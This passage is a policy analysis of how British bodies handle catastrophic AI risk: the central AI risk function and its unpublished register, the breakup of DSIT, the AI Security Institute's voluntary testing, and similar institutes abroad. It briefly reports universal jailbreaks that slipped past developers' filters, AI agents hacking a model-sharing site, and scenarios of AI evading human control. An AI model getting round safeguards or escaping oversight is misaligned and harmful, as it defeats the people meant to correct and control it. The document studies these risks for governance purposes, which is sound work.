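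There is a good case for this design. A language model that drafts letters for a hospital needs much less checking than one that suggests drug doses, and the medicines regulator is well placed to tell the two apart. It began work on rules for AI in medical devices in 2021, two years before the white paper. Regulators can also revise their guidance without waiting for Parliament. By February 2024 the data protection regulator had updated its guidance on fairness in AI, and the competition regulator had reviewed the market for the large models that other products depend on.

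Lord Harper, a minister when the government adopted this approach, still defended it in June 2026. He told the Lords that he opposed a single AI regulator and wanted existing ones to weigh the principles against their duties on growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026)). Regulators had told MPs and peers in February that new powers would not be enough without closer cooperation and more money, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

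Concerns about regulators' funding were reasonable. In 2024 the government offered regulators £10 million to build up their AI skills and tools. An equal split among the 14 bodies it had asked for plans would give each about £700,000, which might pay for a few specialists for a year or two.

For catastrophic risk, a bigger weakness is that the law mostly covers the use of an AI system. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that this puts the burden on the hospital or employer that uses a model rather than the company that built it (Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*). A hospital that discovers a fault can stop using the model but cannot repair it for anyone else.

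The 2024 response sorted AI risks into three groups, which Steptoe's *UK articulates pro-innovation approach to AI* lists as societal harms, misuse and autonomy. Britain has regulators with experience of most of the societal harms, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. The police and security services deal with people who misuse technology. Autonomy risks, mainly advanced AI avoiding human control, have no regulator of their own.

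Ministers partly conceded this. They wrote that the most capable general-purpose models posed a particular challenge to their framework, and argued for binding requirements on the few companies that make them. But they would legislate only when they were confident it was the right thing to do. The government planned to report on this work by the end of 2024, according to Cooley's *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation*, but it lost power that July.

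### A biological attack, regulator by regulator

Suppose a general-purpose model made in California can guide someone with little training through making and spreading a dangerous pathogen, and a man in Leeds pays for an ordinary subscription and starts asking it questions. The table shows what each of the 14 bodies could do about the model before he hurts anyone.

| Body | Field | What it could do about the model |
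|---|---|---|
| Health and Safety Executive | Safety at work, including laboratories that handle pathogens | Nothing, though it can inspect and close an unsafe laboratory |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | Medicines and medical devices | Nothing, unless the developer sells the model for a medical purpose |
| Ofcom | Broadcasting, telecoms and online safety | Perhaps require safeguards against illegal content, if the service searches the web or lets users share its answers |
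| Office for Product Safety and Standards | Safety of consumer products | Probably nothing, because product safety law deals mainly with physical goods |
| Information Commissioner's Office | Personal data | Nothing about the pathogen, which is not personal data |
| Competition and Markets Authority | Competition and consumer protection | Act if the developer misled customers about safety |
| Financial Conduct Authority, Bank of England | Finance | Nothing |
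| Office for Nuclear Regulation, Ofgem | Nuclear sites, gas and electricity | Nothing |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission, Legal Services Board, Ofsted, Ofqual | Equality, lawyers, schools, exams | Nothing |

Ofcom has the best claim to responsibility, but its duties concern what users see on a service. It does not license models or examine them before release. If its officials suspected that a model could help with biological weapons, they would probably turn to the AI Security Institute (AISI), which may have tested it if the developer agreed.

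Other public bodies become involved as the man gets closer to an attack. Government guidance from October 2024 asks companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders and customers, but does not require them to. A 2001 law requires laboratories to tell the Home Office if they hold certain dangerous pathogens, but a man working in his garage would not report himself. The Biological Weapons Act 1974 makes it a crime to develop or produce a biological weapon, so the police can arrest him if they know about him. If they do not and he causes an outbreak, the UK Health Security Agency will deal with it.

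Britain is therefore fairly well equipped to deal with the attacker, his laboratory and his victims. But even if all these bodies did their jobs well, the model would stay on sale to others, because no body has the power to make the developer fix it. A central function that looked for gaps in mandates should find this one quickly.

### How the central function works

DSIT set up CAIRF in autumn 2023. Most of what the public knows about it comes from ministers' short written answers to MPs and peers, above all one by Saqib Bhatti, then a technology minister, which is reproduced on Parallel Parliament's web page *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Together, the answers describe a five-step process.

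1. **Identify.** Officials look at factors that many risks share, such as what models can do, how developers release them, how widely people use them and who might abuse them.
2. **Assess.** They estimate how likely each risk is and how much damage it would do. They also consider how far existing safeguards reduce it and where gaps remain.
3. **Record.** They enter the risk on the AI Risk Register, which covers national security, the economy and society.
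4. **Find an owner.** They identify the department, agency or regulator that should deal with the risk. DSIT kept responsibility for measures that cut across many risks.
5. **Monitor.** They keep watching the risks on the register. The team also prepares common scenarios and maps the causes of risks, so that others can treat the cause rather than the symptom.

"Risk owner" has a weaker meaning in Whitehall than in the five-question test. It may mean only the department listed beside the risk. If CAIRF put the man in Leeds on its register, it might name the Home Office as the owner. The Home Office could work on terrorists and laboratories, but it has no more power over the model than Ofcom has. The register could therefore list an owner for every risk without closing the gap.

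Naming an owner for a risk also doesn't mean that anyone will act on it by a certain date. An MP asked in February 2024 whether DSIT had set a deadline for acting on a risk once it was on the register. Bhatti replied that the right plan depended on the risk, and that "in many cases DSIT is not the lead Department or Risk Owner" (Parallel Parliament). A single deadline for election deepfakes and engineered pandemics would make little sense. But CAIRF is a coordinating body and quite junior, and none of the ministers' answers mentions a power to make another department accept a risk or act on it.

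The central AI risk function is still a sensible response to the underlap that Bach, Wegrich and Lodge described, because it employs a few generalists to look for risks that fall between specialisms.

Scoring risks by likelihood and impact can hide the worst ones. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) has public bodies rate the likelihood and impact of each risk in their own AI projects from 1 to 5, then multiply the two numbers. Any event with less than a 5% chance scores 1 for likelihood. A catastrophe with a 4% chance therefore gets 1 × 5 = 5, while a moderate fault with a 30% chance gets 3 × 3 = 9. A catastrophe with a one-in-100,000 chance also gets 5, although it is 4,000 times less likely.

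This rough method is good enough for a chatbot that answers questions about council tax. Ministers have not said how CAIRF combines its own estimates. If it multiplies them in this way, loss of control may rank so low that a busy official working down the list never reaches it. The National Risk Register, the government's public guide to possible emergencies, is better suited to rare events because its lowest likelihood band is below 0.2%.

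### The register that nobody published

In early 2024 ministers promised to publish the AI Risk Register. They said in one answer that they would begin a call for evidence on its contents in the spring (Parallel Parliament). When an MP asked how many risks were on it, DSIT gave no number but said that publication would start from spring 2024 (Parallel Parliament).

Labour won the general election in July. That December a peer asked whether the new government would introduce the register its predecessor had announced. Lord Vallance, then science minister, said that it already existed and that the government was "considering how best to engage the wider public" on AI risks (Parallel Parliament). He stopped short of promising to publish it. No public version seems to have appeared by November 2026, and the number of risks on the register was still unknown.

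Parts of such a register might reasonably be kept secret, since an entry naming the water companies with the weakest defences would help an attacker. But the government already publishes a version of its secret national risk assessment with the sensitive details removed, and could do the same for AI. Even a list showing only the risks and who is responsible for each would let MPs ask the right minister what they were doing.

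In February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked the Cabinet Office whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, the minister who answered, did not commit himself, but said that DSIT's register already included such scenarios (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). He did not say which department was responsible for them.

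### AI among the national risks

The National Risk Register describes emergencies such as floods, terrorist attacks and the failure of the electricity grid, usually with a scenario that hospitals and councils can use for planning. Tech Monitor reported that AI first appeared in the register in 2023, as a long-term risk, and that critics accused ministers of not knowing how to respond.

The 2025 edition still classed AI as a chronic risk, a label for continuing problems such as climate change and drug-resistant infections. Jarvis said the government had also covered AI in the Chronic Risks Analysis, which he called its first dedicated assessment of medium- and long-term challenges.

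That label suits AI's effects on jobs or public trust, which may build up over years. It suits loss of control less well, because an AI system that escaped its developer's supervision might do most of its damage within days. Emergency planners would then want to know who should call the developer and who could ask internet companies to cut off the system.

The government commissioned RAND, an American research organisation, to study emergency plans for loss of control of AI. In July 2025 RAND recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on signs that it is happening, and that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents, according to a House of Lords Library briefing. In February 2026 an MP asked how DSIT defined loss of control and whether other departments used the same definition. Kanishka Narayan, the junior minister for AI,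 answered that many experts took the possibility seriously and pointed to research by AISI (Parallel Parliament).

In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the Security Service, MI5, warned of "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems" that might evade human control, and said that his service was thinking about how to defend the country from them. His remarks count against the prediction that established agencies will ignore loss of control until an order or an incident forces them to act. They don't refute it, because he did not ask for lasting responsibility for the risk or for powers over developers.

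### The end of DSIT

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and broke up DSIT almost immediately. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet published two days later, explains where DSIT's work went.

| New home | What it received from DSIT |
|---|---|
| Centre of government (the Cabinet Office and a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet) | AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector, AISI |
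| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | Science, research and support for new industries |
| Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Telecoms, online safety, the Government Digital Service |

In the fact sheet, ministers justified the change by arguing that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" but the basis of industry, culture and public services, so each part of DSIT's work belonged with the policies it could help most. A new central AI Taskforce would drive the overall strategy. Narayan was promoted and would be the first AI minister to attend Cabinet.

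Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, called abolishing DSIT a mistake (Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*). She admitted that DSIT had struggled at first to influence other departments, but argued that it had brought related policies together, was starting to work properly, and needed stronger backing from the prime minister. Under the new arrangement, Narayan's job is split between two departments, and the Government Digital Service, which leads the state's own use of technology, belongs to neither. Dunlop also warned that such reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost working time is included.

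Her colleague Alex Thomas was more positive about the other half of the plan. In *Burnham is right to create an Office of the Prime Minister*, he welcomed a stronger office around the prime minister, which the institute had recommended in 2024. But he worried that the old Cabinet Office would survive beside it. He thought the Cabinet Office had become bloated because governments kept giving it work that fitted nowhere else.

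For catastrophic risk, these two arguments conflict. Scharpf's research on negotiation suggests that a team that must persuade other departments to accept unwelcome tasks will do better with the prime minister's backing. But a small team can be overlooked in an office that collects tasks that don't fit elsewhere, especially when its subject is rarely urgent.

The division also separates AI security from cyber security, which The Record describes as a first. AISI went to the Cabinet Office and cyber policy went to the culture department, though an AI-assisted attack on a hospital would concern both. James Ball, a journalist who writes about technology policy, reported that the business department would oversee AI "preparedness" alongside frontier technologies (Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). It is not obvious how AI preparedness differs from AI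 strategy.

### Where did the risk function go?

Neither the fact sheet nor the announcement of the AI Taskforce mentions CAIRF or its register. CAIRF may well have moved to the Cabinet Office along with AI strategy, which would make sense because the Cabinet Office also runs the National Risk Register. But CAIRF's work could equally be described as "preparedness", which would place the team in the business department.

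The best later evidence about CAIRF is the government's toolkit for AI projects, published on 8 September. It encourages departments to share their lists of AI risks with CAIRF, but still places the team in DSIT, which Burnham had abolished seven weeks earlier. It also misnames the team as the "Central AI Risk Toolkit Team". The document uses "toolkit" in several places where "framework" would be normal, so somebody probably replaced one word with the other throughout an older draft. The document is therefore weak evidence that the team still existed in September, and almost no evidence of where it was.

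Such confusion was common that summer. Two weeks after the announcement, MPs complained that ministers' responsibilities were still unsettled and that nobody could tell them where DSIT's civil servants would go, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*. The data protection regulator did not know which department would oversee it (Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*). A consultant who works with the government told Ball he expected to get nothing done before September or October.

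A few months of confusion matters more in AI risk than in most areas of policy. About a week before Burnham took office, OpenAI's agents had hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The team that should have asked which department was responsible for that kind of risk was waiting to learn which department it would belong to.

The AI Taskforce is unlikely to fill the gap. Its remit is to transform public services and promote growth, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. It reports to Narayan and to Antonia Romeo, the head of the civil service. Its chairman, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister and knows about the register, having answered the question about it in 2024.

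City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’* cites unnamed sources who said the plan to abolish DSIT began inside the Cabinet Office. If so, the Cabinet Office proposed a change that gave it AI strategy and a prestigious taskforce close to the prime minister, which is consistent with Dunleavy's theory about senior officials. No department publicly claimed responsibility for the risk register, though a short fact sheet may have left it out.

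### The promised AI bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", which would have dealt with the gap in the Leeds example. The King's Speech that July repeated the commitment, but the government had still not introduced such a bill by November 2026.

The House of Lords Library briefing traces the delay up to the end of 2025. In March 2025 the minister responsible was "continuing to refine" the proposals and promised a consultation. In June the Guardian reported that ministers had dropped plans for a short bill in favour of a broader one in the next session of Parliament. By December Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, was considering action in specific areas rather than "a big all-encompassing bill".

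Ministers had also moved back towards the Conservative approach. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the government replied that expert regulators should deal with most AI systems "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). That is probably right for most systems, but the manifesto promise was about the small number that need a different approach.

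Some critics thought even the original promise was too narrow. One witness told a parliamentary committee that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", which would leave out systems such as ChatGPT (UK Parliament). This is a serious objection for discrimination or fraud, which existing models can already make worse, but a law aimed at catastrophic risk is right to focus on future models, provided it is in force when they arrive.

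Backbenchers have introduced a series of private members' bills to regulate AI, but such bills rarely become law without the government's support. As of autumn 2026, the latest was Alex Sobel's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*.

### One regulator for everything?

Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which on 14 September called for an AI act and a single regulator. The regulator would set policy, monitor companies and enforce the law across every sector. It could test new systems before they reached the market and withdraw dangerous ones. Riskier systems would face stricter rules. The committee also wants the law to prohibit certain uses, such as subliminal techniques, and the development of very powerful systems (Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*).

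The Information Commissioner's Office disagreed with witnesses who faulted the law, telling the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". It may be right about privacy, where it has a statute and long experience.

Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), lawyers at the firm Brabners, raise a more general objection in *AI & Human Rights* that a single regulator might impose the same approach on very different industries and lack specialist knowledge of each. They also note that an act would take time to draft and put into effect. The government's reply to the committee was due by 14 November, but their article, dated 17 November, still described it as expected.

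The proposal could also leave catastrophic risk neglected, because most of the committee's report deals with discrimination, privacy and people's right to a remedy. A regulator set up to protect these rights would receive complaints every week about recruitment software and facial recognition, and would sensibly hire people who understood them. Disasters that have not yet happened, such as a pandemic, would produce no complaints. If Wilson is right about core missions, the regulator's work on frontier models could become a sideline within a few years.

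A regulator that covered only the makers of frontier models would avoid this, and it would not need to know how every industry uses AI. The medicines regulator, for example, could keep checking AI that reads scans. The Conservatives outlined a similar approach in 2024, Labour promised one a few months later, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee returned to a similar idea in November 2026. Both main parties have accepted the idea in principle at some point, but neither has introduced a bill.

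In her September letter to Narayan, Chi Onwurah of the Commons science committee also asked whether AI companies' voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face attack or whether he was considering legal requirements, and she asked for a reply within two weeks (House of Commons). She addressed the letter to him at both of his departments.

### Answers to the five questions, November 2026

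1. **Who must watch the risk?** CAIRF has had a continuing task since 2023 to watch all AI risks, and its register includes loss of control. That is more than any American department can show. But the task comes from ministers rather than a statute, and since July the government has not made clear where the team is.

2. **Who has a right to the facts?** Regulators can demand information within their own fields. CAIRF has no known right to any from developers, and depends on what other departments share and on what AISI learns through voluntary testing.

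3. **Who may stop or change a model?** No British regulator can block the release of a frontier model. Several could act against a particular use, and the police could arrest a person who misused one.

4. **Who has the staff and the money?** Ministers' answers do not give CAIRF's size or budget. The 14 bodies have large staffs between them, but few of those people specialise in frontier models, and the £10 million of 2024 was a small sum to share.

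5. **Who answers for failure?** Narayan is the obvious minister for MPs to question, and he attends Cabinet. He shares AI with a business secretary, a culture secretary and a taskforce whose chairman reports to the prime minister. The register presumably names an owner for loss of control, but Parliament cannot question that department about it without knowing which one it is.

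## The UK AI Security Institute and the institutes modelled on it

The British officials who know most about loss of control over AI work at the AI Security Institute (AISI). They test frontier models before release, and developers have fixed faults they found, although no law requires companies to cooperate. On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors warned the prime minister that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, but they had no power to make any developer slow down.

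### From Downing Street to a laboratory

The idea for AISI came from a meeting at 10 Downing Street in 2023 between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak recalled that the pace of progress had surprised even the company heads. He announced the institute that November at the Bletchley Park summit.

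The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* justified the new body partly on the grounds that companies' own safety research varied in quality. It also argued that some tests need secret knowledge that only governments hold, and that ministers needed to understand AI better before they could regulate it well.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* explains that AISI would not work on bias or free speech and would concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images. AISI also gained a team on criminal misuse, shared with the Home Office. Although these examples all involve people misusing AI, Kyle wrote in a letter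 for the libraries of both Houses of Parliament that danger might also come "from the models themselves", and AISI continued to study loss of control.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It has priority use of Britain's public AI supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has more than 5,000 advanced Nvidia chips. That is plenty of computing power for testing models but far too little for training one that could compete with the leading companies' models. AISI has also given more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers.

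The November 2026 Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The government has not said how much of this will go to AISI.

### Why developers listen

A company that lets AISI test a model gets help from skilled attackers. AISI's red-teamers found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. But the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, reports that the time needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, an improvement of about 40 times.

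In September 2025 Anthropic described a universal jailbreak, found by government testers, that hid harmful requests from the company's filters. Anthropic decided a patch would not be enough and redesigned part of its safeguards. OpenAI reported the same month that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. Some led to product fixes and others to changes in how the company enforced its rules.

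These are good results for a body that cannot give orders, but both accounts come from the companies, which chose what to disclose, and describe faults that the companies were willing to fix. If AISI found a fault whose repair would delay a launch by three months, the developer could release the model anyway.

AISI's findings have also affected government decisions. On 15 April 2026 two ministers warned business leaders that AI models were becoming capable of hacking that had previously required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*). Their warning followed AISI's tests of Anthropic's Mythos, according to WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published his own letter at the same time. Ministers could quickly tell possible victims to improve their defences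 but had no comparable way to make a developer improve its model.

The NCSC's knowledge of real attacks on British networks is useful to AISI, which sees what models can do before criminals get them. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, where AISI's interim director in June 2026, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer.

AISI was also close to the prime minister long before it formally moved into the centre of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advised Keir Starmer on AI while he was prime minister. A technical finding could therefore reach Downing Street without passing through several committees, which avoids much of the "many hands" problem that Thompson described. This closeness also makes AISI's influence depend on a few people and on how much a particular prime minister wants to hear from them.

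### Seventeen days without new models

AISI's access has never been secure. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had not yet let it test models before release. Access then improved a great deal, and AISI helped test Anthropic's Fable safeguards in 2026. But in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

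The model was Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to a set of American organisations. Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days.

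A senior American official told Politico that the US government wanted to secure its own systems before foreign partners saw the models. This is a fair aim for an American official, but British hospitals and banks often run the same software, and their defenders would start fixing it later.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, played down the loss in a letter to a parliamentary committee. His staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and he argued that AISI could examine "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". His argument is reasonable for capabilities, because rival models of the same generation can often do similar things, but safeguards vary much more between companies. Testing Astra might show that the newest models can plan an attack on a power company, but it would not show whether Anthropic's filters would block a customer's request for Mythos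 to plan one.

The episode also weakens Landau's case for a second examiner. AISI is valuable to other countries partly because it might catch something that American testers miss. If the White House decides when AISI sees a model, one political decision can remove that check when it is most needed.

### What the move to the centre changed

In July 2026 AISI moved to the Cabinet Office from the technology ministry, which Andy Burnham was abolishing. In September the Liberal Democrat leader asked Burnham in Parliament about Anthropic's missing model. A spokesperson for the Cabinet Office, AISI's new department, defended the institute's record, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

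The move gave AISI no new powers, and it still has no statute of its own. Its access to models worsened before it improved, for reasons the Cabinet Office could not control. On 30 November, the page on AISI's website that announced the directors' letter still described the institute as part of the abolished ministry.

However, AISI has gained work. Burnham promised at the United Nations in September to help develop principles and standards for the most capable AI, and gave AISI a leading role. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) explains that risks were appearing earlier, while companies were still developing their models. AISI proposed to work with developers on practices that might later become formal standards, but said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

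This supports half of the prediction based on Carpenter's history. In three years, a technical institute with a strong reputation gained several tasks beyond testing and a place closer to the prime minister. It has not gained authority over developers, and its staff have been careful not to ask for it in public. Judging by Carpenter's history, gaining that authority could take a decade or more.

### The letter of November 2026

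De Zoete and his fellow director, Nate Burnikell, signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). It concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement. The directors wrote that companies were already using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development, but that it was highly uncertain how far the process would go.

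On 30 November, Burnham read their main conclusion to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). They also wrote that existing safety techniques had serious limitations and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

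The warning is unusually direct for a British government body. A year earlier, ministers had stressed that AISI's report on trends in frontier AI was not intended to make policy recommendations. But no law specifies what must happen when AISI gives such a warning, so Burnham could have thanked the directors and done nothing more. Developers could reduce the danger most directly, but nothing obliges them to respond to a letter addressed to him.

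Burnham responded quickly by publishing the letter, setting out four principles and announcing a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. His principles are that people must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check the developers' work, and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. He suggested that some of the experts might work inside the companies.

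*We need to draw a line in the sand*, written from 10 Downing Street, calls for the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain hosts its summit in November 2027. AISI is supposed to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the group's earlier meeting in Miami. Britain would also offer AISI's expertise to other countries.

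The G20 works by consensus, so the compact needs American agreement. Trump had called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme" in September. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait a year for the summit, but most of what he could do alone concerned defence against cyberattacks. His Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours and would bring data centres under its rules, but it would not give AISI a right to examine a model.

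The letter may have had less influence than its timing suggests. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter arrived, and a cyberattack had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. He told MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Tom Ough of UnHerd thought it took both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*.

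Weaver and Hood would roughly predict a new committee and calls to company bosses within days of an attack. But Burnham has also made himself more answerable for the result. If he chairs the committee and a warning from AISI goes unanswered, he will find it hard to blame a colleague.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked Burnham whether the developers would accept the four principles. Byrne complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company used AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that people in the leading laboratories had told him that governments needed to intervene. That is encouraging, but a company can want industry-wide rules and still prefer to keep its own test results private.

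### Seven other institutes

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in 10 other countries, often set up with British help. Araujo and colleagues found in 2024 that the first few had no regulatory power, and most of the later ones have none either. Some budgets and staff numbers have probably changed since they were announced, so the table dates figures where it matters.

| Country | Host | Legal basis | Budget | Staff | Powers over developers |
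|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | An IT agency under the economy ministry | Government decision | Within the agency's budget | About 30 in late 2025, with plans for about 200 | None |
| South Korea | A research institute under the science ministry | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Within the research institute's budget | At least 30 planned for 2025 | None, but the ministry can investigate and fine |
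| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Government decision | C$50 million over five years (2024) | Small office that funds outside researchers | None |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University, with funds from the digital ministry's media and technology agency | Government designation | S$50 million for the host centre (2022) | University researchers | None |
| India | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Part of a government AI programme | About ₹205 million for the programme's safety work (2024) | Network of universities and other partners | None |
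| France | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Government decision, without a new legal body | Within its members' budgets | Staff of four existing public bodies | None |
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Government decision | A$29.9 million (2025) | Team inside the department | None |

These bodies differ a lot despite their similar names. AISI spends more in a year than Canada has set aside for its institute over five years. India's institute is closer to a research programme than a laboratory, and France has brought together four existing bodies, including its cyber security agency and a national computer science institute. Japan wants an institute about the size of Britain's, which would make it the most likely of the seven to become a strong second examiner.

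South Korea has gone furthest in law. Its AI Basic Act gives the institute a legal basis and requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, the same as in Biden's order. The science minister can investigate violations and order a developer to correct them. This is close to what the British MPs want, with experts in one body and enforcement in another. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (about £15,000), too little to matter much to a large developer, and the ministry promised at least a year without fines while companies adapt.

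### A network changes its name

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten governments and the European Union agreed to build the network through which the institutes cooperate. It first met in San Francisco that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States as chair. India was not a founding member.

Its most practical work is joint testing. Members give the same tasks to the same models and compare what they find, which shows whether a difference in results comes from the model or from the method. In one exercise, they tested models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English. Later exercises examined AI agents, including whether they would leak sensitive information or help with fraud.

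In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. They dropped "safety" from the name, as the British and American institutes had already done. The new name describes the work fairly well and suits a membership that includes the Trump administration, which wants common measurements more than common rules.

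The change narrowed what members promised one another. Members of a measurement network need only agree on how to run tests, while a safety network might also be expected to agree on when a model is too dangerous to release. The network has no treaty and cannot make developers share models or members share findings with one another. The US and UK were both members when the US government asked companies to withhold models from AISI.

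### Does an institute without power make things worse?

An institute like AISI can give other ministries a reason to do nothing. A busy official who hears that experts are testing the models may assume that those experts can also stop the models. Diekmann's game suggests a similar risk, since assigning a danger to a weak office can keep stronger ones from volunteering.

Some statements by British ministers support this worry. When MPs asked about loss of control in February 2026, Narayan pointed to AISI's research. When reporters asked about the model that AISI had not received, the Cabinet Office said Britain had the world's best-funded institute. Both answers were true, but neither identified anyone who would act if the research went badly. Three years after AISI's creation, the government still had not introduced its promised bill.

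But the bill might not have arrived any sooner without AISI. Starmer's ministers had other reasons to delay, including their hopes for growth, and without AISI they would have known less about what they were postponing. The open letter to businesses and Burnham's change of mind show that findings from inside government can disturb complacent officials. South Korea's parliament passed its AI law a month after the country's institute opened, so an institute does not necessarily deter legislators.

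AISI's defenders also argue, as its founders did in 2023, that testing has to come before rules. A law that banned models above some level of danger would be useless if nobody could measure the danger, and a poor test written into statute might last for years. This was a strong argument when AISI began, and it still applies to detailed safety thresholds because the science remains unsettled, as the directors acknowledge in their letter.

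It is a much weaker argument against giving AISI access to models by law. Even without knowing how dangerous a model is, a government can require the developer to let experts examine it. It can also require companies to report serious incidents before a perfect test exists. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access, incident reporting, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but they use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to the Society for Computers & Law.

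oliritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argued that the case for binding rules had rested on hypothetical abilities in 2024 and no longer did. He cited the thousands of unknown software flaws that Mythos had found. One can accept his argument without turning AISI into a regulator. Britain's air accident investigators have a legal right to wreckage and flight recorders, but a separate authority regulates the airlines. The investigators can be frank with pilots and engineers because they do not hand out punishments.

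Legal access also has limits. Most frontier developers are American, so a British law could require tests before a company sold a model in Britain but could do little about a model kept in a Californian laboratory. A company might also delay its British release rather than defy the White House. Even so, refusing would have consequences under such a law, and ministers would have to decide whether to enforce it, whereas in September 2026 Anthropic could decline without breaking any rule.

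Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should rely less on early access and do more to support British companies that test AI. AISI's free testing software, Inspect, is already popular with other institutes, and AISI could help set requirements for firms that check models used in power stations or hospitals. This would give it a role that the US government could not interrupt. But they warn against overstretching its technical staff, and experts who help to build an export industry have less time to look for signs that a new model resists control.

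AISI's lack of power therefore does harm mainly when ministers treat its existence as a sufficient response to the risk. The most useful correction would be to give a named minister a public duty to reply to its warnings within a fixed time and explain any decision not to act. This would not require a new regulator or agreement about how to measure danger.

### Answers to the five questions, December 2026

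1. **Who must watch the risk?** AISI watches for dangerous misuse and loss of control, and has done so since 2023. Its task comes from ministers, who could change it without asking Parliament.

2. **Who has a right to the facts?** AISI has good access by agreement and no right to any. It lost access to new American models for 17 days in the autumn of 2026 at the request of another government.

3. **Who may stop or change a model?** AISI cannot. Developers have repaired faults that it reported, but they decide which repairs to make and whether to wait for them.

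4. **Who has the staff and the money?** AISI does, more clearly than any other body of its kind. Its weak point is pay, since the companies it tests can offer its experts far more.

5. **Who answers for failure?** Narayan answers to Parliament for AI, and Burnham has taken personal charge of the new Cabinet committee. AISI's directors can show that they warned him in writing. No law requires him to act on the warning or to explain why he has not.

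## The EU AI Office

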